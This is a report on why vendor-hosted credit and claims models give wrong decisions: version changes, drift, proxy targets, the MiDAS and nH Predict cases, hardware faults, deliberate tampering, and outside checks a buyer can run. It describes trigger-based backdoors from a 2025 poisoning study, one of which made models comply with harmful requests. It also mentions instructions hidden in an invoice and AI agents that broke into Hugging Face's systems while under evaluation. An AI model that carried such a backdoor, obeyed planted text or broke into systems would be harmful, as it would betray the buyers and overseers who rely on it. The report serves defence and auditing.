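A better model can also lead to worse decisions if the buyer doesn't know the vendor has switched to it. Suppose a lender used version 7 of a vendor's model to set its cut-off, and refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. Version 8 ranks applicants more accurately, but its estimates are a fifth higher. An applicant who would have scored 9% now scores 10.8%, and the lender refuses her. The vendor's tests may show an improvement, but the lender is still using a cut-off chosen for version 7's estimates.

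The change affects applicants near the cut-off most. It appears in the buyer's records as a step in scores and approvals on one date, without a matching change in the applications. A faulty deployment can cause the same step, so the buyer needs the version number and the vendor's release notes to tell the two apart.

Even a change in a language model's output format can cause trouble. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started to put extra formatting marks around its code. The code itself had not become that much worse. Critics argued that the study's test on prime numbers had also measured a change in behaviour and not a loss of ability.

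A change in a vendor model's behaviour may be enough to harm a buyer. An insurer's software might be written to read a repair estimate as "4300" but receive "$4,300 (including tax)". If the software can't read the new format and records a zero, the claims model will receive a repair cost of zero. Staff may then spend days looking for a fault in the claims model, which is working properly.

The vendor may not have known about the change either. Companies that sell access to language models often offer a general model name that always points to the latest version, and dated versions that stay fixed for a time. A claims vendor that uses the general name can get a new model without changing its own code.

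### Drift and unsuitable populations

A model may also become less accurate while its code and weights stay exactly the same. If *x* is an applicant's data and *y* is the outcome, such as whether she defaults, the population the model meets has the joint distribution

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*)

Drift can change either factor. P(*x*) changes when different people apply, for instance because a lender starts advertising to students. The model's predictions for students may still be accurate, but its training data probably included few of them. P(*y* | *x*) changes when similar people start to behave differently. Suppose 8% of applicants with a certain profile used to default, but 12% do after unemployment rises. The model still returns 8%, so a lender with a 10% cut-off keeps approving them.

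A lender can see the new students in its application data almost at once and measure the change with drift statistics. It can detect the rise in defaults among similar applicants only from outcomes, after the blind period, when it may already have made a year's worth of bad loans.

A model can fail when the meaning of its data changes. Under the US CARES Act of 2020, a lender that agreed to pause a borrower's payments generally had to keep reporting the account as current if it had been current before. A clean payment record could then belong to someone who had stopped paying, and a model trained on earlier records would not account for that. The losses that follow a downturn can closely resemble those from a bad update, but they usually build up over months and also affect lenders that use other models.

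Fraud models also drift because criminals change their methods when the old ones stop working. A thief who learns to keep payments below a certain amount gets past the model without altering it, so the vendor's files will show nothing unusual.

A model can also be unsuitable for a buyer's customers from the first day. A clear example comes from medicine, where outcomes are known within days. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model came from Epic, a vendor of hospital-record software. It gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At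 the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Part of that gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than from different patients. The same problem could arise in credit if one lender counts a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment and another after 120. Before testing a vendor's accuracy claim on its own past cases, a buyer should check that the vendor defines default the same way.

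An unsuitable model has never worked as well for the buyer's customers as the vendor promised in its sales documents, so there is no date when the scores went wrong, as there would be after a bad update.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Developers often train a model to predict something easy to measure that stands in for what the buyer wants to know. If the stand-in is poor, the model can predict it accurately and still lead to bad decisions.

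The best-known example is a commercial model that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because their care cost on average $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. This was partly because Black patients had less access to care.

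Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Switching from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

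The researchers took their results to the developer, which found the same pattern in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the model, to stop using it or show that it did not discriminate. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), by some of the same researchers, advises organisations to write down what they ideally want to predict and compare it with what the model predicts.

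Insurers can make the same mistake with claims. A model that learns from past payments predicts what the insurer used to pay. If adjusters underpaid a certain kind of claim for years, the model will recommend underpaying the next one, and that recommendation will look accurate when tested against past payments. To catch the error, the insurer has to compare the model's recommendations with some other outcome, such as what claimants received after an appeal.

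### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment system treated some very weak signs as proof of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency started work on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to decide as much of each claim as possible. MiDAS belonged to the agency and used written rules, so it was neither a vendor-hosted model nor a machine-learning one. But vendors helped build it, and its findings harmed many people.

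When the system flagged a claimant for possible fraud, it sent her a questionnaire. If she did not return it, or gave certain multiple-choice answers, the system marked her as having committed fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A claimant who had moved and never saw the questions could therefore be listed in the state's records as having committed fraud.

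The agency also averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost his job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. His employer reported $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he appeared to have worked while claiming benefits, even though his claim was honest and his employer's report was correct.

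The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. It then reviewed 22,427 of them and overturned about 93%. A later review covered 28,000 cases. By May 2017 the agency had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Wage averaging accounted for 72% of those reversals. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice, and the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer could supply weekly figures. Some of the claimants may have worked while claiming, but the agency had no evidence of it.

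According to figures the state released in August 2017, 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. The 85% rate is lower than the earlier 93% because it covers more cases.

The agency had fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars. In April 2016 the state's Auditor General criticised the agency for explaining its accusations poorly (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). By August 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which agreed that year to a further $20 million settlement. WCMU (2024) reported that the agency has hired Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS.

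Claimants had less success establishing a clear rule for vendors' responsibility. They sued three contractors as well as agency staff. Two of them, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, had "key roles" in developing the system, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The companies argued that MiDAS had not decided the plaintiffs' claims entirely by itself, and that the plaintiffs could not fairly trace their injuries to the companies (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). A lender's vendor could argue much the same by pointing to the loan officer who signed the refusal.

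### Serving and hardware faults

A sound model can return a wrong answer because of a fault in the software or machines that run it. The vendor's service might fail to reach a credit bureau in time and fill in the missing debt figure with zero. It might cut off a long medical report before the page that supports the claim. One server might still be running an old copy of the model after an update. Other faults of this kind degraded some answers from Anthropic's Claude models in 2025.

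Such faults often affect only some requests, and a second attempt can hide them. If one server in 50 has the old copy and the vendor assigns requests at random, an applicant has a 2% chance of reaching it. If she complains and the lender resubmits her application, it will almost certainly go to a healthy server and receive a different score. The lender can't tell from the two scores which server produced the first one, but the vendor could if its logs record the server as well as the time.

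Processors can also calculate wrongly without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit and colleagues (2021) traced one such fault at Facebook to a single processor core. The core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. The incorrect zero made a program treat some files as empty, and data went missing.

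The damage from a corrupted number depends on which bit changes. Computers commonly store a score such as 0.08 in 32 bits. Flipping the last bit would change it by less than a millionth of a percentage point, which would almost never matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent would turn it into a number with 38 digits, which any sensible check would reject. But flipping the highest bit of the fraction would turn 0.08 into about 0.111, which would look like any other score. A lender that refuses applicants who score above 10% would then refuse one it should have approved.

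Faulty cores are rare, but large AI systems use enough processors to encounter them anyway. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported that Google had found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training to silent data corruption. Both reports come from companies that run their own data centres and can test each machine. Neither report concerns loans or claims, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it causes wrong credit decisions.

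To confirm such a fault, the vendor would have to rerun the calculation on the same core and on another one. A buyer can't run this test because it can't choose the machine. If the vendor has already retired the machine, the cause may remain unknown.

### Staff who defer to the score

Human reviewers can miss errors like these because people often follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) combined results from studies of medical decision-support systems and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

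Reviewers can do better when they have other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. A loan officer who sees only "12%" has much less information to check it against.

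In Michigan, 44% of findings with some staff involvement were wrong, which is very high but about half the rate for fully automated findings. Staff may have caught some errors, or they may have handled different kinds of cases. An employee who followed the agency's practice of averaging wages would have reached the same wrong finding as the software.

Deference is also at issue in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit over health insurance claims. Relatives of two deceased patients brought the case in November 2023. Both patients had belonged to Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The tool comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth's Optum business, so UnitedHealth is better placed to inspect the model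 than most buyers.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare let the tool replace doctors' judgement and ended payment for care that patients still needed. They also allege that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction and disciplined those who did not. If that is true, the company's human reviewers had little freedom to disagree with the tool.

According to the complaint, patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The plaintiffs present the reversals as evidence that the tool is usually wrong, but the figures can't establish that. Out of 10,000 denials, a 0.2% appeal rate would produce 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The true error rate could be far below 90%, and the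 insurer would still have little evidence that the remaining denials were right.

Optum disputes the allegations. It says that nH Predict supports care planning and does not decide claims, and that qualified physicians make the decisions under Medicare's guidance, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

The court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing to continue. Both depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The plaintiffs therefore do not need to prove that the model was inaccurate, and doing so might not be enough to win.

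On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over documents including its analyses of nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, staff performance reviews and pay data, and material from its internal AI review board. The company must also identify the medical directors and care coordinators who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential class members.

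UnitedHealthcare argued that records from before July 2019, when it began using the tool, were irrelevant. The judge disagreed, partly because a US Senate subcommittee had reported in 2024 that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The older records would provide a baseline. A rise in denials could come from the tool, from pressure on staff to follow it, or from a stricter policy introduced at the same time, and the performance reviews and pay data may help distinguish between these explanations. The court has not decided whether nH Predict replaced the physicians' judgement or whether the denials were wrong.

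## How a vendor model can be deliberately altered

Equifax's coding error changed scores for anyone whose report passed through the faulty server. Someone who alters a model on purpose wants to change particular decisions, and usually wants the others to stay the same so that nobody investigates.

Suppose an insurer sends 1,000,000 claims a year to a vendor-hosted model, and somebody alters the model to favour one repair firm. That year, the model wrongly approves 400 of the firm's claims, and the insurer pays $2,500 on each. The firm gains $1 million from 0.04% of the claims. If the model's accuracy was 95% before the change, it is now 94.96%, and a report that rounds to one decimal place will show 95.0% both before and after.

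### Who would alter a model, and why

An outsider might be the repair firm's owner, a gang that sells loan approvals, or an extortionist who threatens to corrupt a lender's scores. Outsiders must first get into someone's systems, which may be getting easier. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warned in July 2026 that the most advanced AI models give attackers an advantage in the short to medium term, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The warning was about cyberattacks in general, not altered scoring models.

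An insider already has access and needs only a reason to misuse it. The closest documented cases come from credit bureaus. The Los Angeles Times' *Fraud at Credit Bureaus Alleged* describes a scheme, begun in 2001, in which a credit-repair firm allegedly bribed bureau employees to remove damaging information from its clients' files. One Experian employee, who took $300 to $500 a week to falsify files, pleaded guilty to fraud. Prosecutors put the scheme's total losses at more than $6 million. Experian said its monitoring had caught the anomalies in her work.

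In a later case, TD Bank investigators noticed in 2016 an unusual number of fraudulent car loans from one dealership near Atlanta, according to Norder (2021), in *Georgian implicated in scheme to change credit scores*. They compared the borrowers' TransUnion reports with earlier ones and often found that the scores had risen drastically. TransUnion then traced all the changes to one employee, who had documented no reasons for them. The criminal complaint alleges that she took more than $22,000 and altered the files of some 80 consumers. The indictment of two men accused of paying her puts the payments at $40,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Men From North Carolina and Georgia Charged*.

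Falsifying the data that the scoring models score is tampering, even though the accused employees did not touch the models themselves. The bribes were small compared with the possible gain, since $40,000 would be 4% of what the invented repair firm makes in a year.

An insider can also hide a change by making it operate only occasionally. The Gazette reported that Eddie Tipton, a former security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, pleaded guilty over his lead role in a scheme to rig US lotteries. He had put code into random-number generators that let him predict the winning numbers on certain dates under certain conditions. The machines used no AI, but the code worked much like a backdoor. The date was part of the trigger, so a test on any other day would have found nothing wrong.

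A vendor may want to change its model's answers, usually because somebody is paying for the change. Practice Fusion, a US company that sold medical-records software, admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the drug company's marketing department helped design the alert. The doctors, like buyers of a vendor model, relied on the vendor's advice, and they did not know who had paid for it. A claims vendor could make a similar deal with a chain of repair shops.

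When a vendor tampers with its own model, there may be no trace of a break-in or a misused password. Its engineers may release the change through the normal process, with every approval, and describe it in the change log as an improvement. The evidence is more likely to be in the vendor's sales contracts, payments and internal emails. Outside certification may not help much either. The US government alleged that Practice Fusion misled its certifier about a feature for exporting patient data, then disabled access to it once the company had the certificate. Practice Fusion settled that allegation without a finding of liability.

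### Where someone could make the change

| Point of entry | Control the attacker needs | What would change in the decisions | Record most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The ability to add or relabel examples that the vendor trains on | The next version of the model approves the repair firm's bad claims | Dated copies of the data, with the source of each example and label |
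| Stored weights | Permission to replace the model file, or control of a machine that holds it | Selected claims or all of them, from the moment the new file loads | File hashes and access logs |
| Software packages | The ability to publish a version of a package that the vendor installs | Whatever the package handles, such as incoming data or outgoing scores | Lists of installed versions, and a comparison of each package with its source code |
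| Instructions and settings | Access to an administrator's account or a configuration file | A rule, a cut-off or the reading of a document, often at once | A history of every setting and instruction, with the editor's name |
| The buyer's connection | Control of the software between the vendor and the buyer's decision | The data on its way out or the score on its way back | The buyer's log set beside the vendor's |
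| Vendor staff | A job, or a stolen login, with authority over any of the above | Any of the above | Approval records that give a reason and a second person's name |

Tampering with training data takes effect only when the vendor retrains the model, which could be months later. Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source* gives the example of an attacker who relabels fraudulent transactions as legitimate, so that the model learns to approve similar ones. In the repair-firm case, a worker at an outside labelling company could mark the firm's inflated claims as honest. A careless worker could produce the same labels. Mondaq uses "poisoning" only for deliberate manipulation, so an investigator who finds wrong labels would also need to know who changed them and whether the errors favour one firm.

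The simplest record of stored weights is a hash, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash almost certainly changes too, but it can't show how the change affects claims. It also can't reveal a change made before the vendor recorded the first hash. In 2023, researchers altered a popular open-source model to spread misinformation and put it on a public site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*. The altered model passed normal tests and misbehaved only on specific prompts. If a vendor built its product on such a copy, the hashes would match from the first day.

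A change to the settings requires much less skill. An administrator could add a rule that approves any claim under $3,000 from the repair firm, and the weights would stay the same. Language models also have standing instructions that the vendor writes once and the software adds to every request. Someone who can edit these instructions can change how the model reads every document, as happened to xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. An investigator who checks only the weights will miss both kinds of change.

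The buyer's own connection needs the same scrutiny. If the vendor's log contains "refuse" and the insurer's contains "approve" for the same claim, the change happened between the two systems, and the vendor's model may be sound. Connections can also carry false data in the other direction. In one US fraud, conspirators altered credit records without breaking into a credit bureau, by using a furniture business's authorised access to e-OSCAR, a system for resolving disputes about those records. The Department of Justice says they deleted or modified over 4,400 legitimate debts in hundreds of people's files.

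When an employee misuses her authority, the access log looks normal because she was allowed to open the file. Approval records are more useful. TransUnion could identify the suspicious changes partly because they had no documented reasons. A vendor that never asks for reasons could not make that check.

### The 2025 poisoning experiment

Earlier work on training-data poisoning generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The study, by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest test of training-data poisoning to date.

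The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). They usually used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, or roughly 260 billion tokens for the largest size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made up of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

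A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a series of random choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers ran 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a success.

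Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. One plausible reason the extra clean data made so little difference is that the trigger appeared only in the poisoned documents, so the clean text contained no examples to counteract the attack.

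Two further experiments gave similar results. In the first, the researchers resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, although further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. In the second, they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further for a particular task. The models learnt to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack, and the poisoned model did about as well as a clean one on standard tests of ability.

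The results don't establish that 250 documents could corrupt credit decisions. Gibberish is harmless and easy to spot, whereas a corrupted claims model has to give believable wrong answers on selected claims and correct answers on the rest. Anthropic notes that earlier work found that more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety rules, were harder to implant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters, or whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a product.

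The experiments used language models, but many credit models are statistical scorecards. A scorecard with 20 variables has no obvious place to store a secret phrase. To help one borrower, an attacker would probably have to shift weights that affect many others, and the lender might notice. A claims model that includes the repair firm's identity as a variable could be more vulnerable, because it learns about that firm only from the firm's own claims. A few hundred false labels on those claims might then outweigh the correct ones, even if the model was trained on millions of claims. This is a guess based on how such models work, and the study did not test it.

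The fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to a vendor that adapts a general language model to read claims. Even there, the attacker has to get poisoned examples into the training set, and Anthropic considers this access a bigger obstacle than the number of documents needed. Anyone can publish a web page that a general model may later read, but a vendor's labelled claims are private, so poisoning them probably requires an insider or a corrupt contractor. A backdoor would be difficult to find without knowing the trigger.

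### Compromised suppliers in 2025 and 2026

IBM's 2025 survey found that 13% of organisations had reported AI-related breaches, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but that category covers far more than altered models. Detailed accounts of single incidents are more informative, and one from March 2026 shows that an attack can start far from the buyer.

LiteLLM is a software package that passes requests from a company's programs to language models. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two altered versions of it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They contained code that searched a computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside address.

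LiteLLM's developers believed the attack had begun with Trivy, a security scanner they used in their release process. If a claims vendor had installed LiteLLM that morning, the insurer would have been exposed through a scanner used by its vendor's supplier. The vendor might not have known it used LiteLLM, because other packages can install it automatically.

Many defences would have missed the change. PyPI (2026) notes that most malicious software on the registry arrives as new packages, for example with names that imitate well-known ones. This attacker altered packages that companies already trusted, including one from the communications company Telnyx. LiteLLM's public source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the change. LiteLLM checked its earlier releases by computing their hashes, searching them for known signs of the attack and comparing each package with the matching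 source code.

Users of LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected because it installs preset versions of its components, so it did not pick up the new release. A vendor can do the same, but must then choose when to install security fixes.

LiteLLM's account describes stolen credentials and mentions no altered model outputs. But an attacker with a vendor's cloud keys might be able to replace the model's weights or change its settings weeks after the vendor removed the bad package. LiteLLM therefore told affected users to change every password and key on their machines. An investigator who finds such a package should ask what the stolen keys gave access to and whether anyone has used them since.

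In July 2026, AI agents broke into internal systems at Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, which were being evaluated at the time, were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets.

### Deceptive documents and an unaltered model

The repair firm could also make its $1 million without altering anything at the vendor, by submitting forged invoices for work it never did. A sound model might approve them. This is fraud, but the model has worked as designed on false information. The evidence is in the claim files, and restoring an earlier version of the weights would not help.

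Loan applicants have similar options. FedPayments Improvement describes "credit profile numbers", nine-digit numbers that some credit-repair companies sell as a substitute for a Social Security number. Applicants use them to try to create a new credit file without their old debts. A model that gives the new file a high score may be processing it correctly.

The line between deception and tampering is less obvious with language models, because a document can contain instructions as well as facts. A claimant might hide the instruction "approve this claim" in an invoice. This wouldn't change the vendor's own instructions or weights, so it too is deception, not tampering. The vendor may still have been careless in letting the model follow instructions in an invoice.

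Deception can also corrupt a later version of the model. If the insurer pays the forged claims and nobody discovers the fraud, the vendor may add them to its training data as honest ones. This is data poisoning if the firm filed the claims to influence the model, and accidental contamination if it only wanted the money, but the training records would be identical in both cases.

One check is to resubmit the same claim under another repair firm's name. If the model now refuses it, the firm's identity affected the decision. An attacker might have caused this, or the model might legitimately use each firm's past record. If the model still approves the claim, a forged invoice becomes more likely, although a backdoor could respond to some detail of the invoice instead of the name.

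### No confirmed case, and what that means

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone altering a credit, insurance or claims model itself, though court records could easily contain one that has gone unnoticed. News coverage consists mostly of warnings and hypothetical examples, such as Mondaq's example of a loan-scoring model that learns to reject applicants from certain regions. The credit-bureau cases are similar, but they concern the data that went into the models.

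Such tampering may be rare, since forging an invoice or bribing a clerk requires less skill and works well enough. But the lack of reports is weak evidence, because a case becomes public only if someone notices the wrong decisions, traces them to a deliberate change and then discloses it. If 20 models had been altered and each case had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each case had a 50% chance, it would be about one in a million. Nobody knows the actual chance of a case becoming public, but there are reasons to think it is low.

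A deliberate change is hard to notice. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) points out that a compromised model leaves no clean log entry and its outputs may shift in ways that resemble ordinary drift. A buyer that becomes suspicious needs the vendor's records, but the contract may not require the vendor to help. Lenders took two months to learn of Equifax's error, even though nobody had designed it to escape notice.

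Even when investigators establish tampering, there may be no trial to make it public. Sternstein (2017) reported that US prosecutors declined to bring charges in a series of cases of tampering with federal student-loan accounts, including six instances by employees of a credit-reporting firm. That episode came to light because one borrower complained that someone had changed the email address on his account. The invented insurer is less likely to get such a complaint, because the people whose claims the altered model approves have no reason to object.

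## What a buyer can test from outside

An insurer that can't count on complaints has to look for wrong decisions itself. Even with only black-box access, it can resubmit old cases to see whether the answers change, compare this month's scores with earlier ones, compare predictions with what later happened, and test whether the vendor is serving the model it sold. A large error may show up within a day, but all four checks could miss the repair firm's 400 false approvals in a million claims.

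### Sending the same cases again

Reference cases are a fixed set of test applications or claims that the buyer sends repeatedly. A lender could use them as follows:

1. It picks, say, 200 past applications that resemble those of its usual customers, including some that scored close to the cut-off, where a small change would alter the decision.
2. It sends each one several times on the first day and records every score, reason code and version number. The differences between these repeats show how much the answers vary when the model has not changed.
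3. It sends the whole set again every day or every week through the live service.
4. It compares each new score with the old score for the same application.

A scoring model normally gives the same case the same score, so even one different score shows that something has changed. Comparing scores case by case also reveals changes that an average would hide. If an update raises 100 of 200 scores by two percentage points and lowers the other 100 by two points, the average stays the same but all 200 scores differ.

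The lender has to allow for models that use today's date. An applicant's oldest account gets older every month, so a sound model's score for the same credit file may change slowly. During the Equifax error, some models used a fixed date instead, so a test file's score would probably have jumped on March 17 and then stopped changing. But a lender can't add an invented person to a credit bureau's records, so it would have needed Equifax's help to run this check.

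Reference cases can't reveal what a backdoor does unless one of them contains the trigger. If *S* is the original model and *S*′ is the altered one, the attacker's aim is that

*S*′(*x*) = *S*(*x*) for every *x* without the trigger

If the attacker succeeds, the original and altered models give the same answers on the reference cases, whether the lender sends 200 or 200,000. A real attacker may be less precise. Retraining a model to plant a backdoor would probably shift other scores slightly, and a lender that receives exact scores might notice the shift without learning its purpose. If the backdoor was there on the first day, the lender would not see even this shift, because its original answers came from the altered model.

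An insurer could include a few past claims from each of its larger repair firms among its reference cases. That would help if the trigger were a firm's name, but not if it were a phrase or an amount in the invoice. A vendor that recognised the reference cases could treat them differently from live ones, so the buyer should replace some of them from time to time.

Language models are harder to monitor because their answers can vary even when nobody has changed anything. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use that variation to detect changes. On most prompts, one token scores far above the rest and stays ahead after a slight change to the model. The method uses prompts on which two tokens tie, so that each has a 50% chance. If a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.05, then by the temperature formula given earlier,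 its chance rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99% at 0.01.

To find such prompts, the researchers sent short inputs three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Checking an endpoint hourly would cost an average of $0.52 per year.

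The cause of most of the other changes is uncertain. The method responds to any change in the answers, which could come from new graphics processors or software, so an alarm justifies questioning the vendor but does not prove substitution. Machine-learning services other than language models also change. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier research that found significant shifts in a third of those it tested.

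### Comparing this month's scores with earlier ones

A lender also has the scores of its real applicants, which cost nothing extra to check. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The lender sorts the scores into bands. If *eᵢ* is the share of applicants it expects in band *i*, usually taken from the data behind the original model, and *aᵢ* is the current share, then

PSI = Σᵢ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

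A band that has grown and a band that has shrunk both add to the total, because the two factors always have the same sign. In this invented example, the lender refuses everyone in the top band:

| Estimated risk of default | Expected share | Current share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.0405 |
| 5% to 10% | 60% | 55% | −0.05 × ln(0.917) = 0.0044 |
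| Below 5% | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.0144 |

The population stability index (PSI) totals about 0.059. Customarily, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one, a rule that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces to an earlier textbook. The lender is now refusing 50% more people than it expected to, but the PSI is still well below 0.1.

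The PSI is attractive because it is fast, and a lender can have the result at the end of the month. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that lenders typically calculate it on recent applicants whose repayment record is not yet available.

The fixed thresholds ignore the number of applicants, a criticism that *A critical review* also reports. Even when nothing has changed, the shares in each band vary by chance, and they vary more in a small sample. With three bands and expected shares that come from a large dataset, the probability that *n* applicants produce a PSI of at least *p* by chance is roughly

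exp(−*np* / 2)

With 100 applicants a month, a population stability index (PSI) of 0.059 or higher would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so a small lender could expect one every year or two without any fault. With 1,000 applicants, the probability is less than one in a trillion. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the index, so a lender can use a statistical test instead of a fixed threshold.

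Chance can also push the index down. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a change in applicants large enough to put the average PSI above 0.25, but the index came out below that level in 27.5% of the simulated datasets. If a band is empty in one period but not in the other, the formula gives infinity, however few people the band contained in the other period. A lender worried about wrongful refusals would probably do better to track the refusal rate alongside the index.

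The PSI depends only on how many people are in each band. If an update gives 100 safe applicants high-risk scores and 100 risky applicants low-risk scores, every band can keep its size and the index stays at zero. The PSI also can't reveal a small scheme. If the insurer approved 80% of claims before the repair firm's 400 false approvals, it now approves 80.04%, and the PSI is about 0.000001.

When the index rises, the lender can't tell from the scores alone whether the model or the applicants have changed, but rescoring the reference cases can help. If their scores are the same as before, the applicants have probably changed. If not, the lender should ask the vendor what it changed.

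### Comparing predictions with outcomes

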